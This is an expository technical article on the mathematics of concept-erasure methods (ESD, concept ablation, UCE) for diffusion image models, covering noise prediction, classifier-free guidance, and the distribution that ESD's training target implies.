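# What the training objectives of ESD, concept ablation and UCE mathematically target

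## Conditional and unconditional noise predictions in a text-to-image model

Concept erasure means editing a trained text-to-image model so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as an artist's style, a cartoon character or nudity. Models such as Stable Diffusion learn from huge numbers of captioned web images, including copyrighted and explicit ones, and retraining on a cleaned dataset takes a great deal of computation. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered its training data. On a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a nudity detector still flagged 417 of its images, compared with 796 from the unfiltered version 1.4.

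Three methods edit the finished model instead. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), from the same paper, fine-tunes the model so that the concept's name steers generation away from the concept. Concept ablation (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2023) fine-tunes the model so that the target concept's name produces what a broader "anchor" concept would, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat". UCE (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, 2023) solves directly for new values of the weights through which the prompt affects the image, without fine-tuning.

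ESD and concept ablation train the model's noise prediction directly. UCE fits the outputs of the weights that bring the prompt into the network, which changes the noise prediction only indirectly. These objectives are more specific than taking a concept out of the model or its weights, which is how all three papers describe erasure. The model can predict noise with a prompt (the conditional prediction) or without one (the unconditional prediction), and much of the disagreement over what erasure achieves stems from the difference between these predictions.

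### Predicting noise

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in steps. Training supplies the examples by running the process the other way. Take a clean image x_0, draw Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and mix them:

x_t = m_t x_0 + s_t ε, with m_t² + s_t² = 1.

The index t sets the noise level. When t is small, m_t is close to 1 and the picture is nearly intact; at the largest t, m_t is close to 0 and only static remains. The network receives x_t, the noise level and a caption y, and outputs an estimate ε(x_t, y) of the noise in the mixture. (The noise level is an input too, but the notation leaves it out.) Training minimises the average squared error

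E ‖ε − ε(x_t, y)‖².

The objective has no other terms, such as one for realism or for agreement with the caption. The caption helps only to the extent that it makes the noise easier to predict.

Stable Diffusion does all this in a compressed space. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) first trains an autoencoder. Its encoder shrinks a picture to a smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns the latent back into a picture. The diffusion model handles only latents. Papers on erasure often call the latent an image, and the mathematics is the same for both.

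### The score and the guess at the clean image

No network can recover the noise exactly, because many different pairs of picture and noise add up to the same x_t. The best it can do under squared error is to output the average of the noise over all those pairs, E[ε | x_t, y]. This average has a second meaning. If x_0 is known, x_t follows a Gaussian centred on m_t x_0, and the gradient of its log density is −(x_t − m_t x_0)/s_t², which equals −ε/s_t. Averaging over every clean image that could lie behind x_t turns the left side into the gradient of the log density of noisy images, so

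∇ log p_t(x_t | y) = −ε(x_t, y)/s_t.

The gradient on the left is the score, which points towards more probable noisy images. The predicted noise points the opposite way. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) treats noise prediction as a reparameterised form of score regression. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces the denoising view of diffusion models to variational autoencoders and the score view to energy-based models, and shows that both describe the same evolution of distributions from noise to data.

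A noise prediction also yields a picture. Solve the mixing equation for x_0 and put the predicted noise in place of the true noise:

x̂_0 = (x_t − s_t ε(x_t, y))/m_t = (x_t + s_t² ∇ log p_t(x_t | y))/m_t.

For an ideal network, x̂_0 is exactly E[x_0 | x_t, y], the average of the clean images that could lie behind x_t. This is Tweedie's formula, for which *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025) cites Robbins and Efron. Because x̂_0 is an average, it is blurry when the noise is heavy. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (Ramanan and Rajagopalan, 2026) states more precisely that these predictions have the same mean as the real images but a strictly smaller covariance. For the study of erasure, the formula is mostly a convenience for translating any statement about an edited model's noise prediction into one about the clean image the model predicts.

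### One network with and without a prompt

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to make both the conditional and unconditional predictions, which they found simpler than training a second network on images without captions. During training, they replace each caption by a null token ∅ with a fixed probability δ and change nothing else. Luo, Yao and Li (2026), in *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, write the resulting loss as (1 − δ) times the conditional loss plus δ times the unconditional loss. Because the replacement doesn't depend on the image, the null token accompanies every kind of image in the same proportions as in the full training set. The ideal ε(x_t, ∅) therefore gives the score of the marginal distribution p(x), the distribution of all training images whatever their captions.

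In Stable Diffusion, the null prompt is the empty string, which, as *DiG-IN* (2023) notes, goes through the same CLIP text encoder as any other prompt. The developers' Hugging Face page gives a dropping rate of 10% for the 225,000 training steps that produced version 1.4. Ho and Salimans had tried rates of 10%, 20% and 50% on a smaller model, where 50% consistently performed worse and the other two performed about equally well. They concluded that the unconditional task needs only a relatively small part of the network's capacity.

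The reason for wanting both predictions is classifier-free guidance. At each sampling step the sampler runs the network twice and combines the results:

ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + α [ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t, ∅)].

The bracket is the guidance vector and α is the guidance scale. At α = 0 the prompt has no effect, α = 1 gives the plain conditional prediction, and larger values extrapolate beyond it. (Ho and Salimans write w for α − 1.) By Bayes' rule, the guidance vector of an ideal network equals −s_t ∇ log p(y | x_t). The sampler subtracts predicted noise, so the minus sign cancels, and a larger α pushes the noisy image harder towards something with caption y but reduces variety. In Ho and Salimans's experiments on 64 × 64 ImageNet images, raising α from 1.1 to 5 increased the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises images confidently, from 66 to 260. FID, a distance between generated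 and real images, worsened from 1.55 to 26.2. The combined prediction looks like the score of p(x) p(y | x)^α, though Luo and colleagues note that the samples generally follow a different density.

Every guided image depends on the unconditional prediction ε(x_t, ∅) as well as on its own prompt, so an edit that changes this prediction affects generation for every prompt.

### How the text reaches the image

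The denoising network in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, a stack of layers that first shrinks the image and then enlarges it again. The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one per token (a word or piece of a word). In each cross-attention layer a matrix W_k converts every text vector into a key and a second matrix W_v converts it into a value. The image side supplies queries, one for each location. The layer then computes

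softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values and d is their length. In words: each location compares its query with all the keys and receives a blend of the values, with the largest share going to the tokens whose keys match best.

In Stable Diffusion 1, the text enters the network only through cross-attention. The noise level enters through the residual blocks (*Generative Models*, 2026), and the prompt affects the remaining layers only after cross-attention has mixed it into the image features. Some later models also feed in a pooled summary of the text. Gandikota and colleagues call the cross-attention parameters a "gateway to the prompt". They compared two similar images of a car, generated from different prompts, and mapped what each kind of layer contributed. The contribution of cross-attention depended on whether the prompt contained the word "car", while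 self-attention, in which locations of the image exchange information, contributed to the car's features either way. This comparison covers only one pair of images, but it is consistent with the training procedure, in which the network learns to denoise many car images without captions.

Cross-attention stays active when the model runs without a prompt, because the empty string also has text vectors, which the same W_k and W_v turn into keys and values.

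### The unconditional prediction as an average over concepts

Both predictions come from one set of images, which ties them together. The density of noisy images is a sum over captions,

p_t(x_t) = Σ_y p(y) p_t(x_t | y).

Take the gradient of both sides and divide by p_t(x_t). Since ∇p = p ∇ log p, each term on the right becomes a conditional score with the factor p(y) p_t(x_t | y)/p_t(x_t) in front, and Bayes' rule identifies that factor as p(y | x_t). So

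∇ log p_t(x_t) = Σ_y p(y | x_t) ∇ log p_t(x_t | y),

and multiplying by −s_t gives the same relation for noise predictions:

ε(x_t, ∅) = Σ_y p(y | x_t) ε(x_t, y).

*Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (2026) works this out for two classes, and *No Training, No Problem* (2024) proves it with an integral in place of the sum, which covers conditions of any kind. To follow one target concept c, split the training images into those that show it and those that do not (written ¬c):

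ε(x_t, ∅) = p(c | x_t) ε(x_t, c) + [1 − p(c | x_t)] ε(x_t, ¬c).

The weight on the concept is the posterior p(c | x_t), the probability that the noisy image x_t comes from a picture of c. Once the concept is visible, how common it is overall matters much less. Grumpy Cat may appear in one training image in a million, but if x_t is a lightly noised photograph of Grumpy Cat, the posterior is close to 1 and the unconditional prediction must be nearly the same as the prediction for "Grumpy Cat". The guidance vector for c, which equals [1 − p(c | x_t)] [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ¬c)], is then close to zero because the prompt adds almost no information.

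A network whose unconditional prediction is accurate for every noisy image can therefore denoise images of every concept in its training data. The prompt has the most influence early in sampling, when the noise is heavy and the picture could still become many different images.

Real networks only approximate this. Errors on a rare concept add almost nothing to the average loss, so the model may predict noise for that concept less accurately with the null prompt than with the concept's name. Captions also describe images imperfectly. The relation is still accurate enough to be useful. Because the unconditional score is an average of conditional ones, *No Training, No Problem* can replace the null prompt with a randomly chosen, unrelated condition and still obtain working guidance. On DiT-XL/2, an ImageNet generator, FID fell from 15.49 without guidance to 6.47 with this substitute. Damaging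 only the model's response to the null prompt would therefore leave its unconditional ability accessible through other prompts.

### A two-component example

A distribution on a line shows all of this with numbers. Let

p(x) = 0.9 N(−2, 1) + 0.1 N(3, 1),

where N(μ, 1) is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. The second component, a tenth of the "images", is the target concept c. Taking it out leaves the complement distribution p(x | ¬c) = N(−2, 1). *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) uses a three-component mixture of the same type in its numerical tests. The unit variances are handy because mixing in noise with m² + s² = 1 leaves them at 1 and only pulls the means towards zero, to −2m and 3m. The noise predictions are then

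ε(x, c) = s (x − 3m) and ε(x, ¬c) = s (x + 2m),

and the posterior and the unconditional prediction are

p(c | x) = 1/(1 + 9 exp(2.5m² − 5mx)),

ε(x, ∅) = s [x + 2m − 5m p(c | x)].

The last three columns give the clean value that Tweedie's formula estimates from each prediction when the noisy point is at the centre of the target component, x = 3m.

| Signal left, m | Noisy point, x | p(c \| x) | Prompt c | Null prompt | Complement, ¬c |
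|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9996 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.72 | 3.00 | 1.94 | −0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 3.00 | −1.40 | −1.95 |

With little noise, the model predicts the noise as well from the null prompt as from the target's own prompt. With heavy noise, the null-prompt prediction defaults to the common component, which is correct because the noisy point could have come from any component.

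### Redirection and removal

"Erasing" c could mean two different changes to these predictions. Write ε* for the frozen original model and ε_θ for the edited one.

Redirection changes the model's predictions for certain prompts. ε_θ(x_t, c) no longer equals ε*(x_t, c), but ε_θ(x_t, ∅) can stay unchanged. In the example, an editor could give prompt c the prediction s (x + 2m), so that the prompt produces samples around −2, and change nothing else. Sampling with the null prompt would still produce samples from the component around 3 about one time in ten.

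Removal means that the model can no longer denoise images of the concept under any prompt, including the null prompt. The unconditional prediction therefore has to change where p(c | x_t) is high, because there it agrees with ε*(x_t, c). The cleanest version of removal drops the concept's term from the average and leaves ε_θ(x_t, ∅) = ε*(x_t, ¬c), which is what ideal training on the dataset without c would produce. The effect is clearest at intermediate noise. Replacing the table's null-prompt column with its last column moves the guess from 1.94 to −0.75 at m = 0.5, but only from 3.00 to 2.05 at m = 0.9, because a nearly clean point leaves little room for any model's guess to differ.

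*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between "guidance-based avoidance", which steers generation away from a concept and may leave the knowledge of it in place, and "destruction-based removal", which suppresses the knowledge itself. The paper also explains why the usual check, prompting for the concept, cannot separate the two. If a model responds to "image of a dog" with a coherent picture of something else, it may have lost its knowledge of dogs or may be steering away from them. The picture's coherence does not settle the question, because a string of random letters also produces a coherent picture. In the example, prompt c can likewise give samples around −2 after either edit, and only the predictions made without that prompt differ.

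## How ESD trains negative guidance into the concept's prompt

ESD begins with an aim close to removal and ends with a loss that performs redirection. The aim, as Gandikota and colleagues write it, concerns the distribution of all images and has no prompt in it:

P_θ(x) ∝ P*(x) / P*(c | x)^η.

P* is the original model's distribution, P*(c | x) is the probability that x is an image of the concept c, and η sets how heavily the edit penalises such images. A model that met this aim would produce c less often even with the null prompt.

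### From the aim to the training target

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. Bayes' rule then replaces P*(c | x) with P*(x | c) P*(c)/P*(x), and P*(c) drops out of the gradient because it does not depend on x:

∇ log P_θ(x) = ∇ log P*(x) − η [∇ log P*(x | c) − ∇ log P*(x)].

To get something a diffusion model can compute, the paper moves from clean images to noisy ones and swaps each score for a noise prediction. All the scores carry the same factor −1/s_t, so it cancels and leaves

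ε*(x_t, ∅) − η [ε*(x_t, c) − ε*(x_t, ∅)].

The bracket is the original model's guidance vector for c, written g from here on. Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of g to the unconditional prediction, while this target subtracts a multiple of g from it. Gandikota and colleagues amplified g tenfold and ran it through the decoder, and the concept's style and attributes were visible in the result.

So far the algebra describes P_θ(x), the distribution of images without a prompt. Its noise prediction is ε_θ(x_t, ∅), and one would expect the training to push that prediction towards the target. The paper assigns the target to the concept's prompt instead:

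ε_θ(x_t, c) ← ε*(x_t, ∅) − η [ε*(x_t, c) − ε*(x_t, ∅)].

The derivation doesn't justify this switch, but there is a good practical reason for it. Suppose an editor followed the aim literally, trained the null prompt's prediction to match the target and left ε(x_t, c) unchanged. The guidance vector for c would then run from ε*(∅) − ηg to ε*(∅) + g, so it would still point towards c but be 1 + η times as long. At η = 1 and a guidance scale of α = 7.5, typing the concept's name would shift the prediction by 14g towards the concept, compared with 7.5g in the original model.

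### The loss and the training loop

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FlowErase-OPD*, write out the loss that the arrow stands for:

L = E ‖ε_θ(x_t, c) − (ε*(x_t, ∅) − η [ε*(x_t, c) − ε*(x_t, ∅)])‖².

ESD's loss includes the edited network's prediction only for the concept's prompt, c. The null prompt appears only in the frozen model's predictions, so no term trains ε_θ(x_t, ∅) or keeps it from changing. The same is true of the edited network's predictions for every other prompt.

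Each training step first generates a noisy image x_t by picking a random noise level and running the edited model from pure noise down to that level, with the concept's name as the prompt and guidance switched on. It then runs the frozen model on x_t twice, once with c and once with the null prompt, and the edited model once with c. In the training code of Gandikota and colleagues, gradients flow only through the edited model's prediction.

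In the paper, training repeats this for 1,000 steps at batch size 1, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 1e-5. The edit therefore uses 1,000 noisy images, none from a dataset, and the editor supplies only the concept's name. Each update first requires a partial sampling run, which Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, criticise as inefficient. Their version of ESD took about 32 minutes to erase nudity from FLUX, a newer and much larger model, while UCE took 12 seconds.

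ESD samples x_t from the edited model, so the loss applies to the noisy images that the model currently generates from the concept's prompt. Early in training, the edited model is still nearly the original, so x_t is a partly denoised image of c. As training succeeds, the same prompt produces images that look less and less like the concept, and the loss gradually stops covering noisy photographs of it.

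Even where such photographs do occur, the target asks for little change. Once the concept is plainly visible in x_t, g is close to zero and the target is nearly the original prediction. The two-component example from above makes this concrete. These are the clean values that each prediction implies at the centre of the target component, with η = 1:

| Signal left, m | Original, prompt c | Original, null prompt | ESD target for prompt c |
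|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 1.94 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | −1.40 | −5.79 |

At m = 0.9, a model that fits the ESD target exactly still denoises the concept correctly when prompted with the concept's name. Nearly all of the edit happens at high noise levels, where the target overshoots the common component at −2. The target's density is therefore not the original distribution with c removed.

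Gandikota and colleagues also tried a variant that shows how much the choice of x_t matters. They kept the algorithm but replaced the sampled images with noised copies of one real painting, Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The edited model stopped reproducing the painting, while Van Gogh's general style and other famous artworks were almost unchanged. The evidence is a set of example images, but the result is consistent with a loss that is computed only on the noisy images used in training.

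### What guidance does to the edited prompt

Users rarely sample without guidance, and the paper's own image-quality and nudity tests use a guidance scale of 7.5. Assume that training has fitted the target exactly and that the unconditional prediction has not moved, so ε_θ(∅) = ε*(∅). Leaving out x_t for brevity, the guided prediction for prompt c is

ε̂ = ε_θ(∅) + α [ε_θ(c) − ε_θ(∅)] = ε*(∅) − αη [ε*(c) − ε*(∅)] = ε*(∅) − αη g.

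The original model would have given ε*(∅) + αg. The edit replaces the guidance vector g with −ηg, which the sampler still multiplies by α. With η = 1 and α = 7.5, the push away from the concept is as strong as the original push towards it. The penalty therefore has strength η, as in the stated aim, only at α = 1, where guidance is off. At the usual α = 7.5, it is 7.5 times as strong.

In practice, an edit stops short of the target. If ε_θ(c) has covered a fraction λ of the distance from ε*(c) to the target, its guidance vector is [1 − λ(1 + η)] g. This changes sign at λ = 1/(1 + η), which is 1/2 for η = 1, 1/4 for η = 3 and 1/11 for η = 10. A larger η therefore sets a more distant target, but a partly trained model's guidance reverses after covering a smaller fraction of the distance.

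The paper's tests of η agree with this only loosely. For models edited to erase nudity, Gandikota and colleagues report that η = 1 removed 83% of cases, η = 3 removed 88% and η = 10 removed 92%. Accuracy on images of ordinary objects fell by 7%, 14% and 34%, respectively. Increasing the nominal push tenfold therefore removed only nine percentage points more cases of nudity, while the loss of accuracy grew about fivefold. These models use the ESD-u variant, which trains layers that every prompt uses, so the assumption that ε_θ(∅) stays fixed is weakest here.

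### Comparison with a negative prompt

Users of Stable Diffusion already had a way to steer away from a concept without any training. They can put its name in the negative prompt, which takes the place of the null prompt in the guidance formula:

ε̂ = ε(n) + α [ε(y) − ε(n)],

with y the ordinary prompt and n the negative one. If y is empty and n is c, the original model gives ε*(∅) − (α − 1) g. That is very nearly what the ESD model does when it receives c as an ordinary prompt. The edit has taken a behaviour that the user could request at sampling time and attached it to the concept's name.

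All the cases so far have the form ε*(∅) + k g and differ only in the coefficient k. A positive k pushes the prediction towards the concept.

| Model | Prompt | Negative prompt | k | k at α = 7.5, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | c | none | α | 7.5 |
| Original | c | c | 1 | 1 |
| Original | empty | c | −(α − 1) | −6.5 |
| ESD, exact fit | c | none | −αη | −7.5 |
| ESD, exact fit | empty | c | (α − 1)η | 6.5 |

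The second row shows why a negative prompt is a poor defence against someone who asks for the concept by name. The two entries cancel, leaving the plain conditional prediction, which still produces c. Gandikota and colleagues tested roughly this case, using prompts such as "Art by [artist]" with the artist's name as the negative prompt. They asked 13 people to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture came from that artist. Images from the original model averaged 3.21, those with the negative prompt 2.22, and those from an ESD model 1.12. The prompts contained more words than the name, so the cancellation was not exact, but the ordering matches the algebra.

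A negative prompt applies to every prompt the user enters, so it also steers "a crowded beach" away from nudity. The ESD loss trains the model only on the concept's own prompt, so it can affect the beach prompt only through weights that the two prompts share. But a user who runs the model on their own computer can delete a negative prompt, while an edit to the weights stays. Gandikota and colleagues go further and say that users cannot circumvent ESD even with access to the weights.

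The table's last row is a reason to doubt this. In an exactly fitted ESD model, the concept's name steers the prediction away from the concept, so putting that name in the negative prompt steers sampling towards c. The strength is 6.5, almost as high as in the original model when prompted with c. This attack needs no retraining and no optimised prompt. How well it works on a real edited model depends on how closely the model fits the target and how little its unconditional prediction has moved. It would fail on a model that had lost the ability to denoise c.

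### The same loss in flow-matching models

A short calculation shows that ESD's loss carries over unchanged to flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, which predict a velocity instead of the noise. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, left ESD out of their FLUX experiments because they considered it incompatible with models that predict vector fields.

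Flow matching mixes image and noise along a straight line, x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε, and trains the network to predict the direction of the line, v = ε − x_0. (*FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the same training objective with time running the other way, which only flips the sign of v.) Solving the first equation for x_0 and substituting gives

v(x_t, y) = (ε(x_t, y) − x_t)/(1 − t).

For a given x_t and t, then, velocity is an affine function of the predicted noise: multiply by one constant and add another, neither of which depends on the prompt. Now regroup the ESD target as

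(1 + η) ε*(x_t, ∅) − η ε*(x_t, c).

The coefficients 1 + η and −η sum to one. An affine map preserves every combination of that kind, because the added constant comes through exactly once. It follows that

(1 + η) v*(x_t, ∅) − η v*(x_t, c)

is the velocity that corresponds to the ESD noise target, and a network that matches one matches the other. The guidance formula has coefficients 1 − α and α, which also sum to one, so the sign change at sampling time carries over too.

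The two losses differ only in how they weight the noise levels. At each level, the squared velocity error equals the squared noise error divided by (1 − t)². This factor is 1.2 at t = 0.1 and 100 at t = 0.9. A network that could fit the target perfectly would learn the same function with either loss, but a real network fits the target more closely at high noise levels when it trains on velocities. This doesn't hurt ESD, since the guidance vector has most of its effect at those levels.

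Other groups have used this form. *EraseAnything* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first erasure method designed for flow-based models. According to Sun and colleagues, the method includes an ESD loss on velocities and a term that suppresses attention to the concept's tokens. Grebe and colleagues write the ESD target in velocities and use it as a baseline on FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

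The choice of weights to train carries over less easily, because these models have no separate cross-attention layers through which the text enters. Grebe and colleagues instead trained small low-rank additions (LoRA) to the query and key matrices of the blocks that process text and image together. For FLUX they used η = 1, a guidance scale of 3 while sampling the training images, and a learning rate of 1e-3, a hundred times the original. The number of steps ranged from 100 for celebrities to 500 for nudity.

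The adapted loss works on names. After the edit, a classifier recognised Albert Einstein in 1 of 100 FLUX images, down from all 100, and the cartoon character Stitch in none. Erasing Einstein also lowered average recognition of three other celebrities from 100% to about 55%. For broad concepts, the share of unsafe images fell from 100% to 4% with simple prompts such as "a photo of bloody gore", but only from 84% to 74% with longer prompts containing the word "blood". One would expect this from a loss that trains on "bloody gore" and relies on generalisation for other prompts.

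On the nudity prompts of the benchmark that Gandikota and colleagues used, the unsafe share fell only from 20.2% to 17.6%. In the original paper, ESD had cut the number of flagged images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 796 to 134. A good part of this gap seems to come from how each group sets up the method and counts, rather than from flow matching, because when Sun and colleagues ran ESD on the same Stable Diffusion 1.4, the count of exposed body parts fell only from 621 to 357.

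### Models with guidance built in

FLUX differs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in another way that affects ESD more than the switch to velocities does. Its developers used guidance distillation, which trains a network to output the already guided prediction in a single pass. Write D for such a network and w for the guidance scale built into it:

D(x_t, y) = ε(x_t, ∅) + w [ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t, ∅)].

With the null prompt, the bracket vanishes and D returns the unconditional prediction, provided that the distillation preserved the network's response to an empty prompt. Putting D in place of ε* in the ESD target gives

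D*(∅) − η [D*(c) − D*(∅)] = ε*(∅) − ηw g.

The final direction is the same as in an ordinary model sampled at α = w, but the amplification happens in the training target instead of the sampler. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuning has to shift the prediction for c by (1 + η) g, and guidance then magnifies that shift during sampling. In a distilled model, fine-tuning has to produce the full shift of (1 + η)w g. The distilled model also returns D_θ(c) without using an unconditional prediction, whereas an ordinary ESD model pushes away from c relative to the edited model's ε_θ(∅).

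Sun and colleagues and *FlowErase-RL* both test ESD on FLUX.1 Schnell, a version distilled to need only a few sampling steps, at a guidance scale of 1.0, which means the sampler applies no guidance. Exposed body parts fell from 602 to 419. For ten object classes, the classifier still recognised the erased object at 55% of its original rate, and it also recognised the nine other objects at 55% of theirs. At that setting, the edit damaged the target no more than it damaged other objects. The missing amplification from guidance is one possible cause. The hyperparameters are another, because both papers take ESD's remaining settings from its official implementation, which Gandikota and colleagues had tuned for a different architecture and for sampling at 7.5.

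## Which distribution the ESD target describes

ESD gives the concept's prompt the target (1 + η) ε*(x_t, ∅) − η ε*(x_t, c). Dividing by −s_t turns this into a score, and collecting the logarithms shows which density the score belongs to:

r_t(x_t) ∝ p_t(x_t)^(1+η) / p_t(x_t | c)^η.

By Bayes' rule, p_t(x_t | c) is proportional to p_t(x_t) p(c | x_t), so all but one power of p_t cancels:

r_t(x_t) ∝ p_t(x_t) / p(c | x_t)^η.

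With no noise, this is the aim from which ESD's derivation started. Gandikota and colleagues describe its effect as minimising the probability of images that can be labelled as c, but that probability falls only indirectly, because the densities of other images grow before normalisation. Dividing by a probability never makes a density smaller, since a probability is at most 1. An image that certainly shows c therefore keeps its original density before normalisation. With η = 1, an image whose posterior is one in a million has its density multiplied by a million, and one whose posterior is one in a trillion has it multiplied by a trillion.

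Someone who wants to remove a concept c, such as Grumpy Cat, has no reason to care whether p(c | x) is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹² for a picture of a teapot. The complement distribution p(x | ¬c) treats the two cases alike because it is proportional to p(x)(1 − p(c | x)), and the factor 1 − p(c | x) is about 1 in both. For an image that almost certainly shows c, that factor is close to 0.

### The complement's score

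To get the complement's score, take the gradient of log p_t(x_t) + log [1 − p(c | x_t)]. The second term contributes

∇ log [1 − p(c | x_t)] = −(p(c | x_t) / [1 − p(c | x_t)]) ∇ log p(c | x_t),

and ∇ log p(c | x_t) is the conditional score minus the unconditional one. In noise predictions, with g again standing for the guidance vector ε*(x_t, c) − ε*(x_t, ∅), this gives

ε*(x_t, ¬c) = ε*(x_t, ∅) − (p(c | x_t) / [1 − p(c | x_t)]) g.

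The ratio in front of g is the posterior odds. Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, start from the same decomposition. ESD's target has the same form with the constant η in place of the odds, but the two behave almost as opposites. The guidance vector itself shrinks as the concept becomes certain, since g = [1 − p(c | x_t)] Δ, where Δ = ε*(x_t, c) − ε*(x_t, ¬c). Substituting this into both formulas gives the size of each push away from the concept:

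- ESD target: η [1 − p(c | x_t)] Δ
- Complement: p(c | x_t) Δ

ESD's push away from c is strongest where the posterior p(c | x_t) is near zero and almost disappears where it is near one. The complement's push grows with the posterior and vanishes for images unrelated to c. The two pushes are equal only where p(c | x_t) = η/(1 + η), which is one half when η = 1.

The mismatch is largest for rare concepts at the start of sampling. If one training image in a million shows Grumpy Cat, the posterior probability of Grumpy Cat given pure noise is also one in a million. The complement needs almost no push at this point because the sample is already very unlikely to become Grumpy Cat, but ESD's push is about a million times stronger. This helps in practice when sampling starts from pure noise, because the strong push acts before the concept has formed and the sample rarely reaches the region where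 the push fails. A sampler that starts from a half-noised picture of the concept gets no such early push.

### The example on clean data

In the two-component example, the harmless mode is at −2 and the concept is at 3, with p(x) = 0.9 N(−2, 1) + 0.1 N(3, 1). On clean data with η = 1, the ESD target's score is −x − 7 + 10 p(c | x), and the complement's score is −x − 2. A negative score points left, away from the concept.

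| Point x | p(c \| x) | Original, null prompt | ESD target | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| −2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.94 | 0.50 | −0.44 | −2.94 | −2.94 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.95 | −4.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.00 |

The ESD score is practically zero at the centre of the concept, where the complement pushes left with strength 5. It pushes left with strength 5 at the centre of the harmless mode, where nothing needs correcting. The ESD score is positive between about x = 1.25 and x = 3, so it pulls points there towards the concept.

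The implied density can be written out exactly. Squaring p(x) and dividing by N(3, 1) leaves three Gaussians:

0.81 e²⁵ N(−7, 1) + 0.18 N(−2, 1) + 0.01 N(3, 1).

Since e²⁵ is about 7 × 10¹⁰, the first component holds all but three parts in a trillion of the total. The main mode is therefore at −7, a region that contains fewer than one in a million of the original samples. The tail of that component is so large at −2 that the harmless mode no longer forms a peak, but the concept still has a small peak at 3.

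The main mode is at −2 − 5η, so a larger η moves it further out, to −17 for η = 3 and −52 for η = 10. Guidance has the same effect, because sampling an exactly fitted ESD model at guidance scale α replaces η with αη. At η = 1 and the usual α = 7.5, the nominal mode is at −39.5.

*ContrastiveCFG* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) classes ESD among methods that weight images inversely to the concept's probability. It shows a similar shift on a toy dataset with two modes of blue points and a third that mixes blue and red. Steering away from red moved the two blue modes entirely off their original positions, although neither contained red points.

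The one-dimensional example may make the problem look worse than it is for images. On a line, the only path left from 3 goes through the harmless mode and past it. Images can move in many directions, and a push along one of them may change features that matter little to a viewer. An ESD model also does not fully reach its target. The algebra shows what the target is, but measuring the resulting damage in a large model requires experiments.

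### When the density cannot be normalised

The example has a well-defined implied density only because both components have the same variance. Suppose instead that the marginal distribution is a Gaussian with variance σ² and the concept a Gaussian with variance σ_c², both centred at zero. The log of the ESD ratio is then, up to a constant,

−(x²/2) [(1 + η)/σ² − η/σ_c²].

For the density to fall off at large x, the bracket must be positive, which requires

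σ_c² > ησ²/(1 + η).

If this condition fails, the ratio is flat or grows without limit, and no probability distribution has the ESD target as its score. With η = 1, the concept's variance must exceed 50% of the full distribution's variance, and with η = 10 it must exceed 91%. Guidance raises this threshold in the same way as a larger η, so at η = 1 and α = 7.5 the threshold is 88%.

For Gaussians in many dimensions, the inequality has to hold in every direction. Real concepts will usually violate it in some direction, because pictures of one cat vary much less than pictures in general, at least in the features that make them pictures of that cat. The complement always has a finite integral, because its factor 1 − p(c | x) is never above 1.

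The inequality can hold at high noise levels even if it fails at low ones, because noise adds the same variance to both distributions and brings the ratio of their variances closer to 1. With σ² = 1, σ_c² = 0.2 and η = 1, it holds while the signal level m is below about 0.79 and fails above it. A sampler would therefore start by following the score of a proper density, but once m passed that threshold, the formula it follows would no longer describe one.

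### What a sampler draws when it follows the target

A sampler uses a noise prediction to update its sample at each step, so it returns an output whether or not the nominal density exists. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows that even when this density exists, guided samplers do not generally draw from it.

To sample correctly from a distribution, a diffusion model needs the score of the noised distribution at every noise level. ESD's derivation defines its target distribution on clean images as a ratio of powers of densities, then replaces each clean score with a noisy one. This produces the score of a ratio of powers of noised densities, whereas correct sampling requires the score of the ratio after noising. The two differ because noising averages a density over nearby points, and averaging does not commute with taking powers.

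It does commute with subtraction. The complement is the original distribution minus the concept's share, rescaled:

p(x | ¬c) = [p(x) − p(c) p(x | c)] / [1 − p(c)].

Adding noise to both sides gives the same equation with p_t in place of p. The complement's score is therefore exact at every noise level, and a sampler that follows this score draws from the complement.

The two-component example shows the discrepancy for ESD. Taking the ratio after noising gives

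0.81 exp(25m²) N(−7m, 1) + 0.18 N(−2m, 1) + 0.01 N(3m, 1).

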